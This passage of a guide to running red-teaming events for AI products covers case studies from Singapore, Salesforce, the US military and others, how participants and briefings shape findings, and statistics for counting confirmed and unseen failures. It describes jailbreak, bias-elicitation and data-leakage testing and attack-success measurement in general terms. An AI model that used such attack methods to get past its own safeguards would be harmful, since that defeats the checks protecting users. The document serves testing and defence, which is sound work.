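| Bloomberg | People from security, AI engineering and finance | Four events | Systems that answer financial questions | 10,400 inputs and 7,340 outputs |
| US military health service, 2024 | Over 200 clinicians and analysts | Autumn | Three models, two medical uses | Over 800 potential problems |
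| Singapore, 2024 | 54 experts from nine countries | Four hours of attacks, after training | Stereotypes in language models | Annotated conversations |
| Singapore, 2026 | Over 80 people from 14 countries | One challenge | Data leaks in AI applications | Observations on leakage |

The American event came closest to an internal one, because the participants worked for the services that might adopt the tools. The Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) describes clinicians and health analysts comparing three popular models. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that also helped to run the 2023 DEF CON event, conducted the exercise. According to the Pentagon's announcement, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, participants tested the models on summarising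 clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. Limiting the event to those tasks made the results more relevant to a purchasing decision than a general attack on the models would have been. The 800 vulnerabilities and biases reported come to about four per participant, but officials called them "potential", so some may be duplicates or unconfirmed.

Singapore's events used invited outsiders, but the organisers prepared them more thoroughly than most companies would. IMDA, the government agency that organised the first event, explains in *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) that participants discussed possible categories of bias in online workshops and then picked the ones that mattered most in their own countries. The timetable in a University of Tokyo report (2024) allowed three and a half hours for training, including an hour on how to label results, and four hours for the attacks, half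 in English only and half in English and participants' own languages. Participants also labelled conversations during the discussion sessions afterwards, when they could still remember what they had been trying to do. In IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), the topic changed from stereotypes in models to data leaks in complete applications.

Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) divided the work differently for GOV.UK Chat, its chatbot for questions about public services. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) describes how content designers and subject experts from several departments compared answers with a quality standard. Separately, GDS red-teamed the chatbot with two specialist government bodies, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence and the AI Security Institute. This division lets people who know the benefits rules concentrate on whether an answer is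 right without also having to think like attackers.

Salesforce used its employees again when it tested AI agents, which carry out tasks for customers as well as answering questions. In ITP New Zealand's *Q&A*, Salesforce's head of responsible-product work describes recruiting staff from many backgrounds to hold long conversations with the agents. In one test, they checked whether a customer who offers to pay with a debit card is treated as fairly as one with a premium credit card. Comparing such pairs is easier for a beginner than inventing an attack, and it can expose a bias that neither conversation would show alone. The company also does lighter testing without a set event. Its *Ethical Hacking Practices Build Trust* describes employees reporting faults they find while trying out products.

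Events with similar names may have a different target. In November 2026 OpenAI announced its next "internal security sprint", in which its staff and researchers from the security company Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems. Because the models are the tools, the exercise will mainly test the company's defences rather than the behaviour of an AI product.

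### Legal, data and personal safeguards

Employees need explicit permission to attack a product, because the same behaviour could otherwise break company rules. Some of the winning attacks at Salesforce involved violations of the company's acceptable-use policy for AI. The permission should name the system, the dates and anything that remains off limits. If another company supplies the underlying model, its terms may forbid this kind of testing, and it might suspend the account during the event if it sees a sudden burst of abuse.

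Legal advice is especially important for systems that produce images, because creating or keeping some images is a crime, even for a test. Before Snap launched its first text-to-image product, it ran a red-teaming exercise with the security company HackerOne. Ilana Arbisser, Snap's technical lead for AI safety, says the legal, policy, content moderation and safety teams all worked closely on the design. Involving these teams in the design means testers know the limits before they start.

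Salesforce asked participants to try to extract customer data. The safest way to test this is to plant invented records and see whether the system reveals them, much as the DEF CON organisers did with a hidden credit-card number in 2023. Reviewers can then recognise a leak at once. Organisers should also decide beforehand who may read the event log and when to delete it, because it will contain working attacks on a product the company may be about to release, as well as any personal details participants typed in.

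Some employees will see disturbing material. Salesforce directs them to free counselling with licensed clinicians from an outside provider, and to a confidential support line for women and for Black, Indigenous, Latinx and LGBTQ+ employees. Both are general staff benefits that people can use after they have been harmed. Organisers can prevent some of the harm by warning participants about each risk area and letting them decline any area without giving a reason.

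Reviewers may need more help than participants because they read the worst output from everyone, while participants mostly see the results of their own attacks and can stop at any time. If three people label each item, as at Bloomberg, at least three more people read every disturbing answer. Organisers can spread this material among more reviewers, limit how long each spends on it, and offer counselling to reviewers as well as participants.

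## How the choice of participants and instructions shapes the findings

Participants can report only the failures they recognise, and they mostly look where they are told to look. The choice of participants and instructions affects the results almost as much as the product does. Organisers usually make both choices weeks before the event for practical reasons, such as who is free and how long the briefing can be.

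### What different testers bring

Employees know the product and its customers. Someone who answers support calls knows what customers ask for and how they phrase it, and an account manager will notice when a summary leaves out the clause a client cares about. An outsider with more testing skill might need weeks to learn these things. But people who work for one employer also share its jargon and its idea of how the product should work, so they tend to try similar things and overlook similar oddities. They may also hesitate to report faults in something their colleagues are about to launch.

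Employees who test AI for risks often share gaps in training. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, most have limited knowledge of languages, society, history, law or ethics, and most testing takes place only in English.

In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe how such gaps affect a test. They interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. All 22 had computer science backgrounds and 15 were doctoral students, so they resemble an AI research group more than a company's whole staff. Several thought experts from other fields would help, but none had worked with one on red teaming.

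They therefore made legal and social judgements on their own. One interviewee, who was working abroad, struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from his home country's. Two were unsure whether song lyrics supplied by a model infringed copyright. Another built a set of questions about social stigmas and kept those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. These decisions are defensible, but a lawyer or a sociologist might have made them differently, and anyone who reuses the prompts also relies on those judgements.

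Language causes similar problems. One interviewee asked a model in English and in Chinese whether long phone use would affect his eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese one dismissed the worry and encouraged him to carry on. Another interviewee said that "that's a good question" is a normal reply in English but sounds strange in Korean. A tester could find the first fault just by translating English prompts, but only someone who uses Korean every day would notice the second.

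Professional experts are most useful for judging how much harm an answer could do. As one interviewee said, "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem", because a model may respond to a dangerous request with instructions that don't work. A group without the relevant expertise will overestimate the danger of some of these answers and miss errors in others that sound sensible. Experts can also miss errors, as the medical experts in Seoul did when they overlooked invented entries that resembled their own notes.

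Companies that can't hire specialist attackers may lose less than they think, because people who already do red teaming can be new to it themselves. *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who were involved in red teaming or closely related work, and more than half had less than a year's experience of it.

As a rough guide, an organiser might expect the following from each group:

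| Testers | What they notice most easily | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The product's developers | Departures from the intended behaviour | Uses they never planned for |
| Sales, support and other staff | Answers that would fail a customer | Technical weaknesses, and harm to people who aren't customers |
| Doctors, lawyers and other professionals | Wrong or dangerous advice in their field | Errors that look like their profession's own habits |
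| Security specialists | Ways around the controls | Mistakes in ordinary use |
| People from an affected group | Slights and stereotypes that others let pass | Faults unrelated to that experience |

### Which failures people recognise

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 960 people in the United States about a fictional chatbot called Waso. The researchers wrote 24 short scenarios, two for each of 12 failure modes, and showed each participant one. Some participants saw only the use, such as asking for a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy, and had to describe something that could go wrong. Others also read what had gone wrong and said how likely it was. The first task is closer to what a tester does at an event.

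Participants asked to imagine a failure mostly named ones that a user can see in an answer. They described poor or unsatisfactory output in 27.8% of responses and invented content in 26.7%. Few mentioned malicious use, improper data collection or a developer's silence about a model's limits, although the researchers had written scenarios with each of these in mind. Li and colleagues suggest that people notice the kinds of failure they have experienced. A company that wants to know whether its product reveals where its data came from, for example, probably has to ask participants to check.

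The scenarios did help people think about consequences. When asked about AI in general, participants who saw risks mostly mentioned effects on society, such as job losses. Given a concrete task, they thought of a much wider range of harms. The recipe scenario and one about a trivia quiz involved the same failure mode, a lack of common sense, but people associated the recipe with bodily injury and the quiz with false beliefs. This supports the use of task cards like those at NYU Langone. However, participants tended to rate physical harm as less likely than other kinds, so organisers testing a medical or household product shouldn't rely on volunteers to choose to test for it.

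Recruitment can also shape the findings. Among the participants, 93% used generative AI, and more than half of those users considered themselves proficient. When explaining their opinion of what the technology can do, 54.8% of participants made only positive comments. Non-users mentioned data collection more often than users did. If an event selects enthusiasts, as training events usually do, its organizers could also invite a few people who avoid these tools and ask them why.

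The survey has clear limits as evidence about events. Nobody tested a real system, and people may recognise a fault on screen that they would never have imagined. The participants came from an online panel and used AI more than the general public. Most scenarios also cast them as ordinary users, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may have discouraged them from thinking about malicious use. Organisers can use this effect when they write role cards, because an event that casts everyone as a customer will probably find benign misuse and few attacks.

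Classifying failures was difficult even for specialists. Eight experts in responsible AI checked the 24 scenarios, with four experts assigned to each. For three scenarios, at least half of the assigned experts disagreed with the researchers about the failure mode. It is therefore better to let participants describe a problem in their own words and have reviewers categorize it.

### Testing by people whom a stereotype targets

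For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans look down on these universities, and employers may rate graduates lower for having attended one. After a 20-minute introduction, each participant had 45 minutes to get a public chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express prejudice against this group. They worked individually online, saved each conversation and rated the result.

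Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. Most struggled at first and improved quickly after their first success. They drew on their own experiences or those of people they knew. One participant, a private tutor, based a test on older colleagues' accounts of parents who wanted only tutors from prestigious universities.

A filter for insults would have missed much of what participants flagged. The most common harmful behaviour, marked 35 times, was assuming that regional universities are inferior. In another 27 cases, the model described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. Participants objected in particular to advice that told a graduate how to overcome the prejudice but never questioned it. Someone from a prestigious university might have found the same advice helpful.

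The success rate of 63% does not show that these participants found more than outsiders would have, because Kim and colleagues had no comparison group and the participants judged their own attempts. Lived experience was also not always enough to decide whether an answer was harmful. Some participants found answers full of statistics upsetting but classified them as safe, because they didn't think their discomfort proved that the model was at fault. The researchers do cite earlier work in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Together with the examples, that work makes a good case for including such people as judges, but a weaker case that they are better at making a model fail.

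Participants' distress rose sharply between the start and end of the task (Cohen's d = 1.08, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large), and their negative feelings rose almost as much. They also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, but their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Some took the model's prejudiced output as the opinion of society as a whole, because they knew the model had learned from what people write.

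Despite the distress, most participants viewed the experience positively and were willing to take part again. They had learned how easily a chatbot could produce prejudice, and they valued helping to protect others. Fourteen said that 45 minutes was too short. The study had no control group or later follow-up, so there is no way to tell how much of the distress came from testing a stereotype about oneself, or how long it lasted.

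These participants had more protection than most employees would. The researchers warned applicants about the content and excluded seven who showed signs of trauma. Participants received full payment even if they stopped early, and staff trained in counselling psychology watched for distress. The session also included a breathing exercise, a long conversation afterwards and an offer of free counselling. The researchers did not test which of these measures helped.

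An employee may find it harder to stop, especially with a manager in the room. Organisers should therefore never assign people to test prejudice against a group they appear to belong to. They can invite volunteers privately or pay people from outside the company for this testing. Kim and colleagues also recommend counting a good, unprejudiced answer as a success. Several of their participants felt relieved when a model resisted their prompts, but the scoring counted that as a failure. Developers could use those answers as examples of what the product should say.

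### How instructions change the results

The text of the briefing also affects what participants find. Feffer and colleagues identified thirteen dimensions along which the instructions in their 228 exercises and methods varied. Four concern the text itself: how narrow its subject is, how long it is, whether it contains examples and whether it defines harm. The other nine concern the rest of the exercise: the participants' expertise, the system under test, the rules of behaviour, each person's role, the method of evaluation, the format of reports, the limits on time or attempts, whether people work simultaneously, and the incentives.

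Limits on message or conversation length can keep participants from finding failures that take long messages or many turns to produce. One exercise limited each message to 30 words, and another gave no points for conversations that went beyond a set number of turns. The Korean participants took nearly seven turns per attempt on average, and one attempt took 26, so a strict limit would have cut many of their attempts short.

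Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment in which AI models did the attacking. They took five sets of instructions written for people by Anthropic, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute, the security company Gray Swan and the Korean university KAIST. The KAIST instructions came from the study by Kim and colleagues. A language model rewrote each set for every combination of three areas of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) and three levels of specificity, producing 45 variants. The least specific variants named only the area, the middle ones named a type of harm within it, and the most specific ones named a particular harm of that type.

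An attacking model wrote 100 prompts for each variant and refined them automatically. The researchers ran 22,500 attacks with these prompts on five target models, and 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored every response from 1 to 10, with 6 or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Names only an area of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a type of harm within the area | 16.1% |
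| Names one particular harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

The average success rates at each level of specificity hide differences between types of harm. For autonomy and physical harm, the success rate fell at each step from broad to specific. The rise at the last step came only from psychological harm, where the rate went from 20.7% to 16.0% and then to 22.7%. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target model, 13.9% of physical harm attacks succeeded under the broad instructions and about 5% under either narrower version. Feffer and colleagues explain that naming a severe harm led the model to refuse, while vaguer requests got through.

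A company might still prefer the narrow instructions in that case. If a model resists nearly every attempt at a serious harm, the developers learn something useful about their guardrails, even though the event looks less productive. A high score may also come from participants repeatedly exploiting one easy weakness, as with Salesforce's leaderboard. Rewriting a briefing just to raise the success rate may therefore produce less information.

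Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge, while long ones supply plenty of material. Medium-length instructions may restrict the attacker without supplying enough material to compensate. After they adjusted for the other features, short instructions did better than long ones, so the ranking of the two depends on the method of analysis.

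The differences are real but modest. Changing the area of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. Starting from a success rate of 17%, those factors would raise it to roughly 20% and 21%, so the area of harm mattered nearly as much as the model. The four features of the instructions together explained only about 6% of the variation in results, although the outcome of a single attack is always hard to predict.

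The figures for examples and definitions need the most caution. The rewriting didn't add or remove examples or definitions in any of the five original texts. The averages imply that two of the five had examples and two had definitions, so the gap between 21.7% and 14.4% is a comparison of two organisations' instructions with those of three others. Those texts also differed in tone, rules and much else, and Feffer and colleagues say such differences may account for part of the effects. They found the same patterns when they used a stronger commercial model as attacker and as target, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because the instructions still came from the same five sources.

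It is also uncertain how far the results apply to people. The effect of examples is the more likely to carry over, because people imitate what they see, as the NYU teams with sample prompts did. The Korean participants said that templates helped but that examples closer to their subject would have worked better. Examples may therefore produce both more successes and more repetition.

The effect of definitions is less likely to carry over to employees. Feffer and colleagues suspect that a formal definition of harm can trigger a model's safety training and make it refuse, and employees have no such training. The experiment doesn't contradict the advice to define success in writing, because the judging model used the same scale throughout and so the definitions could not have made the scoring stricter. A cautious organiser could keep the briefing short and put the definitions beside the button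 for flagging an answer, so that participants read them when they have something to judge.

### Open and assigned testing

Organisers have to decide how much of the search to direct. Open instructions let people find faults that nobody expected, but people don't spread themselves evenly across the possible faults. *STAR* (2024) explains that testers drift towards weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit, that prizes for obvious harms make this worse, and that a group with similar backgrounds will write similar attacks. More attempts cost more and may only produce further examples of the same fault. Free choice can leave coverage uneven, as it did at DEF CON in 2023.

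Assigned areas guarantee that someone looks at each risk on the list, and people who spend an hour on one subject get past the obvious attempts. But nobody then has a reason to look for anything else. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed one person who fixed 22 categories before testing began and another who collected conversations first, then sorted them into six types of risk. Fixed categories serve the purpose of the test but may miss unexpected harms. Sorting the conversations afterwards can capture those harms, but the categories then depend heavily on who does the sorting.

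A lack of findings is hard to interpret. If an event turns up no privacy faults, the product may protect privacy well, or the briefing may have steered participants towards other problems. As Feffer and colleagues point out, an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that participants were never told to look for. Organisers should keep the exact briefing with the results, including the scoring rules and any spoken advice, and record how many hours participants spent on each area.

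Most companies will want some of both approaches, and they can combine them in several ways:

| Design | What it offers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Open throughout | The most room for surprises | Uneven coverage |
| Assigned throughout | A known amount of work on every listed risk | Little chance of finding unlisted risks |
| Open, then assigned | A chance to fill the gaps left by the open round | People explore before they have much skill |
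| Assigned, then open | More skilled exploration | The list still influences what people try |
| Half the teams on each | A direct comparison of the two | Fewer people on each task |

For a first event, an open round followed by assigned areas seems the best choice. Participants start without seeing the organisers' list, so it can't limit their ideas. During a break, the organisers can check which risks nobody has tested and assign those first. With 48 people, eight areas and a two-hour second round, each area would get six testers and 12 hours of testing in total.

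The weakness of this order is that people explore when they know least about the product. The Korean participants needed an early success before they became effective, and most wanted more time at the end. A short practice task on an unrelated subject would help people get started, and an open half-hour at the end would let them follow up on anything they noticed while working on their assigned area.

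Organisers can also assign testers more than a topic. *STAR* discusses parametric instructions, which have blanks that organisers fill differently for each tester. One person might look for privacy faults as a new customer writing in Spanish, while another looks for bad financial advice as a retired customer writing in English. These combinations spread testers more evenly than the instruction to "test privacy", and they make gaps in coverage easy to see. However, eight risks, five types of user and four languages make 160 combinations, more than most events could cover, so organisers have to choose the ones that matter most for their product.

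Assignments should reflect what each person knows. A lawyer will learn more from an hour testing legal advice than an hour testing offensive jokes, but adding a colleague from another department helps because they will ask the questions a client would ask.

Feffer and colleagues present their simulations as a reason to study human testers. A company that holds regular events could do part of that work cheaply by randomly giving teams either open or assigned testing, or a briefing with or without examples, while keeping the product and the time the same. Reviewers who don't know which briefing each team had would then count the separate faults each team found.

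## How to count failures and estimate what was not found

An event produces a log of conversations in which participants have marked some answers as faulty. Reviewers have to turn that log into findings, which are failures they have checked, classified and judged for severity. They can use the findings to estimate how often the product fails and how many kinds of failure nobody has seen yet.

In this invented example, a travel company tests a customer-service chatbot before launch. It gives 81 employees two hours, and each writes 24 prompts, for a total of 1,944, the same number NYU Langone recorded. The employees work in two groups, one in London and one in Manchester, and neither group sees the other's results. Together, the groups flag 240 answers as faulty.

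### From a log to a list of findings

Reviewers usually reject a large share of what participants flag. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) states that at Singapore's 2024 event on stereotypes, trained annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 responses that participants flagged in person, or 60%. They accepted 61% in an online round a month later, compared with about 42% at DEF CON in 2023. The Singapore rate also varied a good deal between countries and languages, so a company can't assume that another event's rate applies to its own flags. If the travel company's reviewers accept 60%, they have 144 confirmed failures.

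Participants also miss failures, so reviewers should read a random sample of the 1,704 answers that nobody flagged. If they read 200 and find four failures, that 2% rate suggests about 34 missed failures in the whole log. With only four cases, the 95% range is wide, from about 9 to 86.

Reviewers can save time by asking the quickest questions first. At the 2024 DEF CON event, 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and *To Err is AI* compares judging each one to a small peer review. The judges examined a report fully only if it passed quicker checks, and they sent most reports back at the first stage. They asked whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. A company also needs a written standard to compare answers with. For example, reviewers cannot tell whether a chatbot has misstated the refund policy until someone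 has written down what it should tell customers about refunds.

Judges most often rejected submissions because they showed only a single example of a known weakness. A single failure may be due to chance, so the judges wanted evidence of a systematic flaw. After complaints, the judges introduced a $50 reward for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 reward for systematic failures. Participants then began to mass-produce single prompts of one kind, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying for that kind. Because the log was complete, participants couldn't submit ten failures and hide the ninety attempts that produced none. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their own data.

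#### Duplicates

Reviewers next group the failures by type. Three participants might each get the chatbot to promise a refund the company doesn't offer, one for a flight, one for a hotel and one in Spanish. These could be one type or three. Reviewers can merge reports if they expect one repair to fix them all, and split them again if the developers find separate causes. They should keep a count of the reports for each type, because the estimates later in this section depend on it. In the example, the 144 failures fall into 42 types.

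#### Reproduction

Someone then has to run the prompt again with the same model version and settings. At Singapore's 2026 event on data leaks, identical prompts sometimes leaked the hidden information and sometimes didn't, according to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), so one clean rerun proves very little. If a prompt fails one time in ten, the chance that five reruns all pass is 0.9⁵, or 59%. It takes 29 clean reruns to bring that chance below 5%. Reviewers should record "failed in 2 of 30 runs" rather than just "could not reproduce", which developers tend to read as "not a real fault". They should also vary the prompt, since a failure that still occurs when the wording changes will affect more customers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also has organisations triage successful attacks and turn some of them into reproducible test cases.

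#### Labels and severity

Each type then gets a risk area, such as privacy or false information, and a severity rating. Some failures need two labels. An invented refund rule, for example, is false information that can also cost a customer money. The DEF CON judges consulted legal experts to assess the harm in some reports, and sometimes had to find out whether a chemical formula in an answer was for something dangerous or illegal.

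*Llama 2* (2023) reports that when Meta tested the models, participants rated the degree of risk on a five-point scale after each conversation. It is best to rate how bad a failure would be separately from how often it happens, because otherwise a clumsy greeting that forty people reported can rank above a leaked passport number that one person saw once.

### Whether reviewers agree

Two reviewers can agree on nearly every answer and still disagree about most of the failures. This happens because failures are rare, so both reviewers call most answers harmless. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

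κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Correcting for chance agreement can greatly change how reliable an evaluator appears. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared a person's labels on 1,040 model responses with those of automatic evaluators, including OpenAI's Moderation tool. The person counted 48 responses as successful attacks. The tool missed 35 of these and flagged 45 others, so the two agreed on 960 responses, or 92%. But two raters who flagged that many responses at random would have agreed about 90% of the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.21.

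*Llama 2* reports a related effect in Meta's safety evaluation, where raters agreed less about models that broke the rules more often. Three people rated each response, and the majority decided whether it broke the rules. Agreement ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 on a different chance-corrected scale. The flagged answers from an attack event resemble the sets of responses with lower agreement, so a company should measure agreement on the flagged answers alone, before the reviewers discuss their differences. High agreement across the whole log may only mean that most of the log is harmless.

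Written definitions help, but they don't settle every dispute. In *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025), three people labelled 1,000 model responses after discussing the definitions and choosing examples. They still disagreed about how helpful a response had to be to count as harmless rather than as a refusal. Singapore's annotators had trouble with answers that might be either biased or true, such as a claim that one profession pays more than another. Several disliked having to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", and some wondered whether a sliding scale would work better.

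A scale records more than a pass or fail label, but someone still has to decide which scores count as failures. For a small event, it is simpler to add a third label, "unclear", with a note of what the reviewer would need to know to decide. The company can then report its results twice, once with the unclear cases counted as failures and once without.

### What counts as success

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another model. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 research papers on red teaming and found that 66 reported this rate. Only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or let the judging model decide what counted as harm.

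To find out how much this matters, the researchers collected 2,080 responses from two Llama models under two attack methods and judged them all with eight evaluators from the published papers. One evaluator counted every response that didn't contain a typical refusal phrase. Three were classifiers, models trained to recognise harmful text, and the other four were different sets of instructions to GPT-4o.

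For the weaker attack, the person's labels gave success rates of 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The evaluators' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, nearly all of which were failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the person had labelled as successes.

Their results differed on which model was safer. One classifier gave the older model a success rate of 4.4% and the newer one 1.9%, while OpenAI's tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The person's labels showed no real difference between the models. The first classifier had missed successes on the newer model, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool classifies a response without the request and had flagged many refusals, mainly of requests about weapons.

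Some of these are mistakes, but others are differences of opinion. Asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues separate whether the model did what the request asked from whether the result could hurt anyone, two questions that evaluators tend to mix. The pirate story arguably did what the request asked but couldn't hurt anyone. The paper's guideline depended on the stakes. For weapons or hacking, a response with steps counted even if the steps wouldn't work, while fake news counted only if it could plausibly cause harm.

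Scoring rules also affect the success rate. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5. The same ratings gave a success rate of 4.6% if a score of 3 was enough and 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

The study's first author assigned all the human labels, and could test code but might not recognise a false claim about an unfamiliar country. Another careful reader would have labelled some responses differently, so the labels are only a reference point. Even so, the stronger attack had a far higher success rate than the weaker one under every evaluator, ranging from 66% to 97%. A company can probably trust a fall from 60% to 5%, but a fall from 7% to 5% could come entirely from a change of evaluator.

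Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes:

reported rate = (share of real failures caught × true rate) + (share of sound answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

In their example, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge grades 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the reported failure rate is 46% for one and 60% for the other.

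The same formula shows why repairs can look less effective than they are. Suppose the travel company's automatic judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 4% of sound answers. If the true failure rate is 5%, the judge reports 8.3%. If the developers then halve the true rate to 2.5%, the judge reports 6.2%. The reported rate falls by only about a quarter because most of the remaining flags are false alarms. The company could check a few hundred of the judge's decisions by hand to estimate its two error rates, then use them to estimate the true failure rate.

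The prompts can distort a failure count as much as the judge can. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activity from an earlier study. They concluded that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were fine. A model that answered all ten helpfully would have looked very unsafe.

### Dividing by what?

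A rate also depends on what the company divides by. Suppose the travel company's 1,944 prompts came in 486 conversations, 120 of which contained a confirmed failure, and that 66 of the 81 participants found at least one. The company could then publish any of these figures:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Confirmed failures ÷ flagged answers (144 ÷ 240) | 60% |
| Confirmed failures ÷ all prompts (144 ÷ 1,944) | 7.4% |
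| Conversations with a failure ÷ all conversations (120 ÷ 486) | 25% |
| Participants who found a failure ÷ all participants (66 ÷ 81) | 81% |
| Confirmed failures ÷ hours worked by all participants (144 ÷ 162) | 0.89 an hour |

All the rows are correct, but a press office and a safety team would probably choose different ones. The first row is the least useful measure of the product because it mostly reflects how careful participants were about flagging.

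Success rates at real events vary just as much. At Singapore's 2026 event, every participant solved at least one challenge in English and one in a regional language, so the success rate by participant was 100%. Only six of the more than 80 participants solved every challenge. Between 22% and 48% of English attack attempts succeeded, depending on the category of attack. Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, in a month-long public contest to attack AI agents. The tasks, the people and the length of the contest were all different, so the gap does not show that the Singapore systems were ten times weaker. Participants who can try as often as they like for a month will also accumulate many failed attempts, which lowers the success rate.

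The number of tries affects the measured success rate even when two teams use the same model and the same prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method got 392 answers to each harmful request, and an automatic scorer picked the most harmful one for the judge. The second got only one answer to each request. If a request has a 1% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The higher score may therefore be due more to the number of tries than to the method. The researchers also sampled 50 answers to each of 160 unmodified requests from another study, using a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

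The single-try rate is the better guide to benign misuse because most customers ask once, while the best-of-many rate is closer to the risk from malicious use because a determined attacker will keep asking. A company that reports either rate should state the number of tries, and it has to keep that number the same if it wants to compare this year's event with last year's.

In 2023, Meta measured failures against the effort needed to find them. More than 350 people, including employees, contractors and outside specialists, tested Llama 2 over several months. For each exercise, Meta calculated how many prompts per person per hour led to a response that broke its rules. For the smallest chat model, the average fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. A tester needed about 33 minutes on average to find a violation at first, and more than two hours by the end.

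This measure is useful because it counts time, which a company can budget for, but it also depends on the testers. A fast typist finds more failures per hour in the same model. Testers may also get faster with practice, which would hide some of the model's improvement, or run out of ideas, which would exaggerate it. Meta doesn't say in its account whether the same people took part in each round. The measure is most convincing if new testers with similar skills attack the old and new versions in random order, without knowing which is which.

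### What it means to find nothing

The travel company planted invented customer records in its test system, and a search of the log shows that none of the 1,944 answers revealed one. To see how reassuring this is, suppose a failure happens with frequency *p*. The chance that one prompt avoids it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent prompts all avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So the chance of seeing it at least once is:

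1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Testing 1,944 prompts gives about an 86% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses at least once, but only a 2% chance for one that occurs once in 100,000. A chatbot with a million uses a day would still produce the rarer failure about ten times daily.

The formula also gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures in *n* prompts. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a value very close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,944 prompts, the 95% upper limit is about 0.15%, which would allow about 1,500 leaks a day at a million daily uses.

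#### Prompts from the same person

Even that limit is too optimistic, because it treats the prompts as independent. Someone who is curious about refunds will ask about refunds all afternoon, in the same style and with the same spelling mistakes. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the formula:

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of prompts per person and *r* is the correlation between the results of one person's prompts. With 24 prompts each and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the 1,944 prompts provide about as much information as 347 independent ones, so the upper limit rises to about 0.9%.

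| Frequency of the failure | Chance of seeing it in 1,944 independent prompts | Chance with an effective sample of 347 | Occurrences in a million daily uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 29% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 3% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 0.3% | 10 |

The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, and the right value will differ between failures. A company can estimate it from a failure that occurred by checking whether the cases cluster among a few people. Whatever the exact value, adding people helps more than collecting more prompts from each person. If 243 employees wrote eight prompts each, the total would still be 1,944, but the effective sample would be 810. With only 81 employees and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample can never exceed 405, however many prompts they write.

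#### Attack prompts and ordinary use

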